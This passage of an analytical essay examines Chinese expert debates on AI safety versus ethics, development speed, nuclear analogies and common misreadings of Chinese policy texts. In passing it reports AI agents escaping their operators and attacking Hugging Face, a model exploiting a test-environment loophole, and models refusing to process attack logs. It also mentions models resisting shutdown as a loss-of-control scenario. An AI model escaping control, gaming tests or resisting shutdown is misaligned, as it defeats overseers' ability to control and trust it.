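If independent groups and donors turn different priorities into a feud, China's few independent groups should show signs of one. Concordia AI, which specialises in frontier risk, doesn't attack people who work on fairness. A quarrel can also start without nonprofits. Of the four researchers who answered the pause letter, only Timnit Gebru ran a nonprofit.

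A related explanation is that effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers, is tiny in China. Much of the movement is longtermist, and it gave American critics of AI safety a single opponent with donors, conferences and a philosophy. Its small size in China is partly its own choice. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*, a post on the movement's forum, advised waiting longest to promote its ideas in Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic. The vocabulary was also awkward, as one candidate for "existential risk", 生存危机, differs by one character from 生化危机, the Chinese title of the zombie game *Resident Evil*.

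A commenter in *Question about contacting EAs in China* says the caution of Benjamin Todd, a prominent effective altruist, delayed most Chinese translations for many years. A small group later helped get two books on catastrophic risk, *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice*, translated into Chinese, but *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* still recommended avoiding broad publicity.

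Forum posts provide little evidence that effective altruism's small size in China explains the absence of a rivalry, though the small size itself is hardly in doubt. Japan offers a test, because it has a free press and Japanese was on the same list of languages. If Japanese ethicists and safety researchers also coexist quietly, the lack of an effective altruist movement probably matters more than the Party. The explanation's weak point is that Chinese worry about catastrophe never depended on effective altruists. Critics of that worry could have started by criticizing Zeng Yi or Huang Tiejun.

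### A small circle and a late arrival

The same few professors advise on almost every AI question. A young scholar who mocks extinction warnings may find that Zeng or Xue Lan is reviewing their next application. Both men have built their careers on safety and ethics, so neither has much reason to set one against the other.

On this account, open hostility should be easier to find among people far from the committees. The sociologists and lawyers who criticise delivery platforms and facial recognition are mostly outside the group that signs warnings about catastrophe, but they ignore the subject instead of attacking it. The absence of a rivalry may also explain why Zeng and Xue could work on both subjects, since nobody had made them choose.

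Timing may also have mattered. When loss of control entered Chinese regulation, the ethics committees and cybersecurity bodies already had offices and staff, and they added it to their work. According to Reuters, the guidelines on AI agents that regulators issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities. The officials who wrote them treated it as one cybersecurity risk among several. Britain, by contrast, created a new institute for frontier risk, which had its own staff and budget to defend.

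This explanation fits the institutions better than the people, since by 2015 some Chinese scientists were already writing about machines that surpass humans. If late arrival has prevented a public rivalry, friction should grow as frontier specialists acquire their own institutes and budgets. It is too early to tell, because Zeng's safety institute and the China AI Safety and Development Association date only from 2025.

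### Whether the two causes compete for money and attention

A rivalry over priorities is unlikely unless people think that one cause gains at the other's expense. Official Chinese usage contrasts 安全 with development, which puts concerns about fairness and loss of control on the same side. Separate research funding may also reduce competition. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, an article on comparisons between AI and nuclear technology, acknowledge a grant from the National Social Science Fund. Engineers usually apply to a different national fund, so a philosopher of privacy and an alignment researcher seldom compete for the same grants. Su and Jia do worry that AI absorbs too many resources, but they think the technology that comes next is likely to lose out.

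But the same article has the best evidence against this explanation. Su and Jia advise experts to distinguish short-term from long-term risks when they talk to the public. Otherwise, they warn, "superintelligence" and doomsday scenarios will dominate the discussion and people will neglect more realistic present problems. Critics of the pause letter said nearly the same thing. So at least two Chinese scholars regard attention as limited. But they don't accuse anyone in China of wasting it, and they cite a paper by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh called "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI" for support.

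### What present evidence can separate

The evidence rules out only the crudest explanations for the absence of a public rivalry, namely that Chinese experts never disagree in public, that none of them fear catastrophe, or that none of them think talk of catastrophe crowds out other subjects.

Most of the proposed causes would produce the same public silence in mainland China, and they are hard to separate because the same state restricts charities, chooses the experts and assigns each new risk to a ministry. A comparison with Japan could isolate the effect of lacking a movement. The next few years should test the explanation based on the late arrival of frontier risk as a concern, and an anonymous survey of younger researchers could test the influence of the field's small circle. Political pressure and the lack of independent groups are the hardest to separate, since the first largely causes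 the second.

The most plausible explanation is that no feud started because no movement arrived to provoke one, and because safety and ethics rarely competed for the same money. Political control would then mainly affect how visible a feud would be if one did start. The silence of 2019 and 2020 fits this explanation, but the evidence is thin.

### How fast to go

Chinese experts' public disputes divide them along other lines, the most familiar being how fast to develop AI. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in 2026 whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to meet the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, quotes the remark as an example of how unhelpful the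 global debate has become. She points out that a DeepSeek paper co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy", and that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a test environment. Given these examples, Chinese developers may not need to speed up to feel the risks.

The preference for speed has a long history. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a tradition of treating science as a main engine of development and state-building. A contributor to a forum on AI governance in *Twenty-First Century* (June 2026) contrasts what Chinese legal philosophers call 規範主義 (normativism), which favours strict regulation of research, with 加速主義 (accelerationism), which favours promoting innovation, and adds that accelerationists don't ignore the dangers. People worried about ethical problems, such as biased hiring software, and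 people worried about safety problems, such as a model that copies itself, could both be normativists.

### Whether American warnings are sincere

A second dispute is over what American companies want when they talk about catastrophe. The law scholar Zheng Ge answers in detail in an interview with the magazine 文化纵横, *4700亿美元蒸发后，美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026). In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for tighter chip controls, measures against copying American models and compulsory safety tests before release. Zheng calls this 选择性减速, "selective deceleration", because in his view nearly all the restrictions would fall on Chinese companies and open models and none on Anthropic. He argues that compulsory tests would cost a large laboratory almost nothing but might put a small one out of business. He compares them to the British Red Flag Act, which required someone carrying a flag to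 walk in front of each motor vehicle, and which he says really protected the carriage trade.

Zheng accepts that safety is a public good, and thinks open models help provide it. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, needed to analyse an attack by OpenAI's escaped agents in July 2026, several commercial models refused to handle the dangerous material in the logs, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai. Zheng concludes that closing a model can hamper defenders without stopping attackers, and that outsiders need open models to check companies' safety claims.

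The example shows that open models help defenders, but not how much they help attackers, who can also download them. Reuters notes experts' concern that people can modify and redistribute such models with little oversight. Amodei has a commercial interest, but a rule can profit the company that proposes it and still be necessary.

Zheng is hard to assign to a camp. An American ethicist would recognise his suspicion of corporate power, and a safety researcher would share his interest in independent audits. But he also says that a lack of home-grown models, tools and talent is the greatest insecurity (最大的不安全) for China, which neither would expect.

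The official press has covered the warnings in more than one way. On 10 September 2026 the *Global Times* told Chinese readers, in a report Cowhig translated, that three Anthropic researchers feared out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. It has also denounced Anthropic's calls to slow down as a "Cold War" tactic, in the words of a *Straits Times* headline. A reader could accept both articles, because AI may be dangerous and an American company may still be using that danger against China.

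### Whether AI is like nuclear technology

The third dispute is more academic. Yoshua Bengio has argued for controlling AI development much as governments control nuclear technology. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison looked to nuclear arms control for lessons, and in July 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a regulator modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Su and Jia think comparing AI to nuclear technology is misleading in two ways.

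Su and Jia call the first mistake the 颠覆性技术误区, or "disruptive technology" fallacy. AI and nuclear technology are alike mainly in that each differs from the other technologies of its time, which is a poor reason to borrow the policies of one for the other. Nuclear research developed in secret, tightly controlled laboratories. AI depends heavily on open collaboration and becomes valuable by spreading into many uses, so in this respect it is closer to solar power. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but may not know who has the material, whereas neither regulators nor developers of AI can say in advance what form the harm will take or where it will appear. Su and Jia call this 共同无知 ("shared ignorance").

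The second mistake is the 冷战误区 (Cold War fallacy). Washington and Moscow traded little and could settle many issues between themselves. China and the United States depend on each other economically, and any AI agreement would also need companies and many other governments. The two scholars add that people sometimes choose an analogy because it suits their policy, and they accuse American hawks of promoting the Cold War analogy to win support for a tough China policy.

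Su and Jia's case is stronger for the use of AI than for its production. Training the largest models takes many scarce chips, which governments can track more easily than they can track users. Su and Jia come close to conceding this when they recommend regulating the components through which AI spreads instead of the finished products. Nuclear inspection works similarly, covering uranium as well as bombs. They also noted in 2025 that AI had not caused anything like the Cuban missile crisis that would push governments to cooperate. That is still true, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI systems can escape their operators.

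The footnotes of these two critics of doomsday talk show how poorly the English labels fit. They cite an article by Zhu Rongsheng and colleagues for the view that China and the United States can learn from Soviet-American cooperation on nuclear proliferation, then quote an earlier report by Chen Qi and Zhu in support of their own argument. One alternative they prefer is a comparison with electricity, for which they cite Fu Ying, a leading figure in Chinese frontier safety and one of the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association.

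### Marxists against Silicon Valley

Chinese Marxists criticize American accelerationism, the belief that society should let technology develop as fast as possible. Lu Zhoulai (2026), in *技术加速主义不是资本主义未来的答案，而是问题本身*, traces it to a left-wing manifesto of 2013, whose two authors wanted to speed up technology to get beyond capitalism. In his account, the American right then adopted the idea to rescue capitalism from stagnation.

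Lu thinks the rescue will fail. Railways and electricity took decades to spread, which gave governments and workers time to adjust, but a handful of American companies gained control of AI models, computing power and data within a few years. Labour's share of income keeps falling, producing "ghost GDP" (幽灵GDP), output that appears in the national accounts while consumption shrinks because workers have less to spend. Lu also accuses American companies of treating poor countries as free sources of data. He claims, without giving a source, that each new AI job in the United States destroys dozens of old ones.

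Lu raises monopoly, labour, energy use and data colonialism, as does the more radical end of the English-speaking ethics camp. But he doesn't direct these criticisms at AI safety researchers. He also largely exempts China, arguing that national strategy guides its technology while capital guides America's, though the history of Chinese delivery platforms is hard to reconcile with that exemption.

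Other critics similarly oppose American acceleration while welcoming China's. In *A PRC Marxist Critique of AI Accelerationism*, Cowhig (2026) reports that Lei Yu, of the School of Marxism at Central China Normal University, argues that accelerationists thoroughly misunderstand Marx. A Chinese critique summarised in English as *'accelerationism': new US tech industry doctrine* objects to the doctrine's elitism and neglect of harm, then urges China to view it "dialectically" and pursue independent innovation.

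According to the magazine's introduction to his interview, Zheng says that accelerationism and effective altruism share a root in the belief that technology moves by its own force and that democratic deliberation only slows it down. This grouping is the oddest from an American point of view, because accelerationists and effective altruists openly oppose each other in the United States. If many Chinese scholars see them as two branches of one Silicon Valley ideology, a Chinese ethicist who dislikes longtermism will criticize people in Silicon Valley rather than a colleague in Beijing.

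### Rivalry out of sight

Perhaps the rivalry exists and outsiders can't see it. The ministries do compete, but each seems to want a share of both ethics and 安全, so their competition doesn't set one field against the other. A hidden rivalry is more likely in grant panels, because their discussions are private. An engineer could mark down proposals on fairness for years without anyone outside the panel knowing. Counts of awards by topic would help test this. If money for research on discrimination fell as money for alignment rose, a hidden rivalry would seem more likely, although a change in government priorities could produce the same pattern.

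Private contempt is even harder to rule out, because foreign visitors meet the Chinese experts who accept invitations to international meetings, and these experts are the least likely to insult another specialty in front of guests.

The claim that a rivalry exists but is hidden can be tested only if it specifies where signs of the rivalry would appear. Likely places include Hong Kong journals, work published abroad, and barbed remarks in academic articles. Su and Jia's sentence about doomsday scenarios might be one such remark, although they aim it at public discussion in general. The disagreement in the Hong Kong journal's forum is over regulation. So far, there is little positive evidence of a hidden rivalry between safety and ethics. Such a rivalry would do less damage than the American one, because students and journalists can't take sides in a dispute they don't know about.

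### Consensus and its price

Consensus has practical benefits. TC260 has revised the Framework every year, and the Framework came to include loss of control without a public fight over whether it should displace discrimination. Companies are also more likely to follow advice they helped to write.

The drawback is that the argument over which risk comes first can take place without outsiders hearing it. Geopolitechs observes that academic debate seems to have little influence on policy, which suggests that most scholars don't hear the argument either. People with less standing than scholars, such as delivery riders or Uyghurs under surveillance, have no part in it. Zhou's complaint that "the true public remains absent" from negotiations over AI in America applies at least as well to China.

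Public disputes also produce information. Zhou's article draws on figures disclosed by American funders and institutes, and on an investigation by an American writer, Kevin Bass, into who pays whom. Chinese companies and ministries disclose so little that no one could write a comparable article about Beijing. In China, a hostile magazine investigation that the government let circulate led to delivery workers' first concessions. Consensus among experts has been good at adding new dangers to official lists, but finding out who is already being hurt has required people willing to criticize others harshly in public.

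## Common errors in reading Chinese AI documents from outside

Most foreigners never hear Chinese experts argue in person, so they rely on pledges, standards and official translations. Even careful readers can draw opposite conclusions from these documents, as two analysts did in 2025 about the safety commitments that Chinese AI companies had recently signed.

### Singer and the China Media Project

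In January 2025, a month after 17 companies signed the pledge, Singer wrote that a "surprising consensus" had emerged among leading developers in China and the United States on "the need for safeguards". His main evidence was the pledge's resemblance to the Seoul commitments. He also explained that a Chinese text that looks home-grown might still be connected to an international effort. Beijing often launches a domestic project in "Party-speak" shortly before it joins an international one, because a policy needs Chinese roots to be legitimate at home. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on frontier risk from Britain's 2023 summit.

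Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, objected in July 2025. He thought dialogue about catastrophic risk was worthwhile, but warned that foreigners were reading their own meaning into "AI safety". To find the companies' meaning, he looked at the national standard for testing chatbots before release, whose list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to that standard, which had been in preparation since at least February 2024. He argued that they therefore knew what regulators meant by 安全 when they signed.

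Colville also cited sample test questions that one of the bodies behind the standard had helped to write. They treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and some public art as possible extremism. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model named some but also mentioned government-sponsored initiatives.

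Colville overstates Singer's position in his criticism of it. He presents Singer as finding a "strong similarity" in how two communities think about preventing catastrophe, but Singer used those words to compare two documents, and the consensus he described concerned safeguards in general. Singer also pointed out that the Chinese companies had not promised red lines. But he never mentions censorship in his article, and readers need to know about it to guess what a Chinese company's "safety team" does.

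The chatbots' evasions that Colville cites show that Chinese companies censor their models, but not that they neglect weapons or runaway agents. His harshest examples also come from the sample questions, which supplement the chatbot standard but aren't part of it. The pledge can't settle the matter, because in it the China AI Industry Alliance mentioned neither catastrophic risk, which Singer brought in from Seoul, nor political content, which Colville brought in from the standard.

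Singer doesn't seem to have answered Colville directly. The closest thing to a reply came that October, when Sheehan and Singer granted that control of political content had driven China's binding rules, and added that China weighs development more heavily than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also mentioned a fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". If officials see it that way, concerns about political control and about losing control of AI are hard to separate, since an official who cares only about the Party's power still has a reason to worry about a model that nobody can stop.

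*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, later took a similar view to Colville's in a section titled "AI safety as political control in China". But both sides could quote Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to China Daily, he wrote that the second AI Safety Governance Framework aims to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

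### Evidence that would favour either side

Statements are easy to make, so decisions that require a sacrifice would be the best evidence. Singer's reading would be stronger if more Chinese companies delayed or weakened products because of dangerous capabilities, as Moonshot did in October 2026, or if regulators added scored questions on weapons and loss of control to the pre-release test. Colville's would be stronger if the signatories' safety teams consisted mostly of content reviewers, or if the CAC held back chatbots over political answers but passed ones that explain how to make a nerve agent. Companies and regulators publish too little for outsiders to run most of these checks. For now, the evidence better supports Colville on what regulators enforce and Singer on the direction in which Chinese policy has moved.

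Readers can sometimes narrow down what 安全 means without new data by looking at the surrounding text, as Sheehan (2024) does in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that produces a blueprint for economic and social policy, called for a system to oversee AI 安全. It listed this call among measures on disasters, food and drug safety, and biosafety, and dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concluded that 安全 here referred to large-scale threats to public safety, not content control. He was less sure which threats the leaders had in mind, because an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms but no frontier risks.

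Later documents fit Sheehan's reading. Concordia AI reported that the revised national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI 安全 among the things to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. So neither Colville's reading of 安全 in a chatbot standard nor Sheehan's reading of it in the plenum document can be assumed to apply to other kinds of document.

### "Safety" or "security"

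Building an argument on the English translation of 安全 is risky. The companies' pledge of December 2024 has "Safety" in its English title. Its successor, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), issued in the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), puts "Security" first. Both Chinese titles contain 安全 once, in the same phrase, 人工智能安全承诺, so the change in the English titles is not evidence that national security overtook safety in the seven months between them.

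Translators can also hide a familiar compound. CSET, an American research centre, translated the title of a draft national standard from China's market regulator (SAMR) and standards administration (SAC) as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. The English title separates "Safety" from "Data", but in the Chinese title 安全 directly follows 数据, forming 数据安全 (data security).

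Sheehan is more careful. He writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning open, and picks one word only where it doesn't.

### Guidance that looks like law

China's AI security governance framework is voluntary, but CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025) calls it "an updated set of rules". AGORA, an American database of AI policies, labels the China AI Industry Alliance's pledge "enacted", a word that suggests legislation, so anyone who uses that label to count China's AI laws will wrongly include the pledge.

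Readers also make the reverse mistake of assuming that a law must constrain companies more than guidance does. The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law is statutory, yet Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* points out that it creates no new obligations for developers. By contrast, the law scholar Wen Yuheng saw a "benchmark" in the third Framework. The Chinese text of his television interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), uses the word 尺子 (ruler). Regulators can measure a company against such a benchmark, so the company's lawyers may well spend more time on the Framework than on the AI article.

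### Official English and second-hand summaries

China Daily published excerpts from Wen's interview in English. Its introduction credits the Framework to "the Chinese government", which makes a technical committee's guide sound like a cabinet decision. The excerpts also leave out an exchange about American technology executives who want to slow AI development and describe China's strength in AI as a risk to US security. Wen called this view 片面 ("one-sided"). Readers of the English version see a specialist explaining categories of risk and miss that he was also defending China.

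Official translators can weaken a sentence as well. In the Party's own English translation, the Third Plenum called for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The official English omits the word "regulation", which hints that rules might follow.

Summaries can introduce further errors. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reported that the first Framework had three types of risk, including "derivative" risks such as job losses, electricity use and loss of creativity among students. TC260's own English text has only two types, inherent and application risks. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024), published two days after the Framework, reported this correctly.

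This seemingly small mistake affects the question of whether Chinese experts separate safety from ethics. A reader who relied on the Geopolitechs newsletter would think that TC260 had treated loss of control as a derivative risk from the start, when it first filed the subject under "Ethical risks", next to discrimination. The reader would also miss most of what changed in 2025. The newsletter is otherwise a useful source, and the article links to both official texts, so readers can check the claim in a few minutes.

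### Famous names and silence

Colville quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as writing that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." Clark attributes one opinion to a whole country, and Colville does something similar when he describes how "China" understands safety.

Even the most prominent scientists disagree. At the World AI Conference in July 2024, according to Sheehan, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen argued for an urgent shift of research towards safety, while Gao Wen of Peking University described artificial general intelligence as a distant possibility. Yet Gao had co-written a 2021 paper warning that, without countermeasures, such a system would be catastrophic by default. A reader can therefore cite Gao as either a worried or a relaxed Chinese scientist, depending on whether they quote the paper or the speech.

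Including institutions that rarely appear at international meetings widens the range of views further. The head of a national security research office at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank close to the security authorities, published an essay on AI 安全 in December 2024. Concordia AI reports that the risks listed in the essay include cyberattacks, deepfakes and developing AI more slowly than other countries, but that the essay doesn't explicitly discuss loss of control. A reader who knew only the signatories of the international warnings would not expect that list.

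Another error is to treat the absence of visible opposition to AI in China as public consensus. The Human Rights Foundation's statement *Asia-Pacific (China)* (2026) warns against this because the state has silenced many of the journalists, labour advocates and lawyers who might object. The warning is sound, but the absence of visible opposition doesn't prove that there is hidden opposition either.

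Where open criticism is scarce, differences in emphasis can help readers compare views, although they don't reveal what the writers disliked. After the first Framework came out, researchers at four institutions wrote commentaries for a journal that a government cybersecurity body oversees, where an attack on the Framework was unlikely. Concordia AI's summary shows that their emphases still differed. Researchers at a standards institute wanted more technical standards, while one from the cybersecurity body stressed human control and value alignment. A third team called catastrophic risks "unknown unknowns" and quoted Geoffrey Hinton, the Canadian computer scientist who warns about them.

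### The Tsinghua glossary

Sometimes the Chinese term is unsettled. In December 2025 Tsinghua CISS published a bilingual glossary entry on 失控 (loss of control) by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. He found no established definition of the term as it applies to AI, so he built one from the word's two senses: a system straying from human aims, and people losing the ability to supervise it.

He then lists two kinds of loss of control. In the first, an agent leaves its intended path because of badly matched goals, poor management of resources or drift over time. The second, which he takes from the second Framework, is extremists learning about weapons from a model. English-speaking researchers would call this misuse, and it doesn't fit his definition very well, because the model may be doing what its user asks. If Chinese and American negotiators agreed to "prevent loss of control", one side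 might mean stopping a model from resisting shutdown, and the other might mean keeping information about certain chemicals out of training data.

Li's countermeasures broaden the term again by including guardrails that filter a model's inputs and outputs to keep generated content controllable, compliant (合规) and safe. In China, compliance includes political compliance, so Colville could find support for his argument even in an entry on runaway AI.

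The English half of the entry can also mislead readers, because it introduces the danger from extremists with the words "Without insufficient management". Read literally, this means that the danger arises when management is good enough. The Chinese, 如不能有效管控, means "if it cannot be effectively controlled".

Li is also hard to place in either English-speaking camp. Besides the Framework, he draws on two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" means that the state supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. "Effective control" requires proof that the state gave direct orders for the particular act. Li suggests putting "the AI system" in place of the armed group. Suppose a company trains an agent and plans its work, and the agent breaks into a computer without being told to. The company controls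 the agent under the overall control test but not under the effective control test. Calling Li a safety researcher because he writes about loss of control, or an ethicist because he doesn't build models, would hide that his ideas about responsibility come from law.

### Five questions for one sentence

Readers can avoid most of these errors by asking who issued the text, whether it binds anyone, whom it addresses, what the Chinese term is, and what the text requires. The first promise in CnAISDA's 2025 pledge includes a good sentence to practice on. In English, companies will "Proactively define realistic security and safety risk baselines". The Chinese is 主动设定符合实际需求的安全风险基线.

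1. Issuer. CAICT, the think tank under MIIT, led the work and launched the text with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and others. The sentence is therefore poor evidence of what the CAC wants.
2. Legal force. It has none. CAICT plans to follow up with disclosures and tests, so a company that ignores the promise may face awkward questions but not a fine.
3. Audience. CAICT addressed both Chinese and foreign readers. It launched the pledge at a session that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio attended. In the preamble, the Chinese refers to winning the trust of society (社会信任), while the English has "the trust of the international community".
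4. Chinese term. 安全 appears once, and the translators turned it into two English words. No prefix such as 内容 (content) or 网络 (network) narrows it. The phrase behind "realistic" means "that meet actual needs", which leaves the company to decide what it needs.
5. Requirement. Each company has to choose some baseline. The sentence doesn't specify which risks it should cover, how strict it should be, whether the company must publish it, or what happens when a model crosses it.

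A company would keep this promise if it had only one baseline, whether that concerned biological weapons or answers about Taiwan. The sentence therefore gives little support to either Singer or Colville, but even one signatory's list of baselines would help decide between them.
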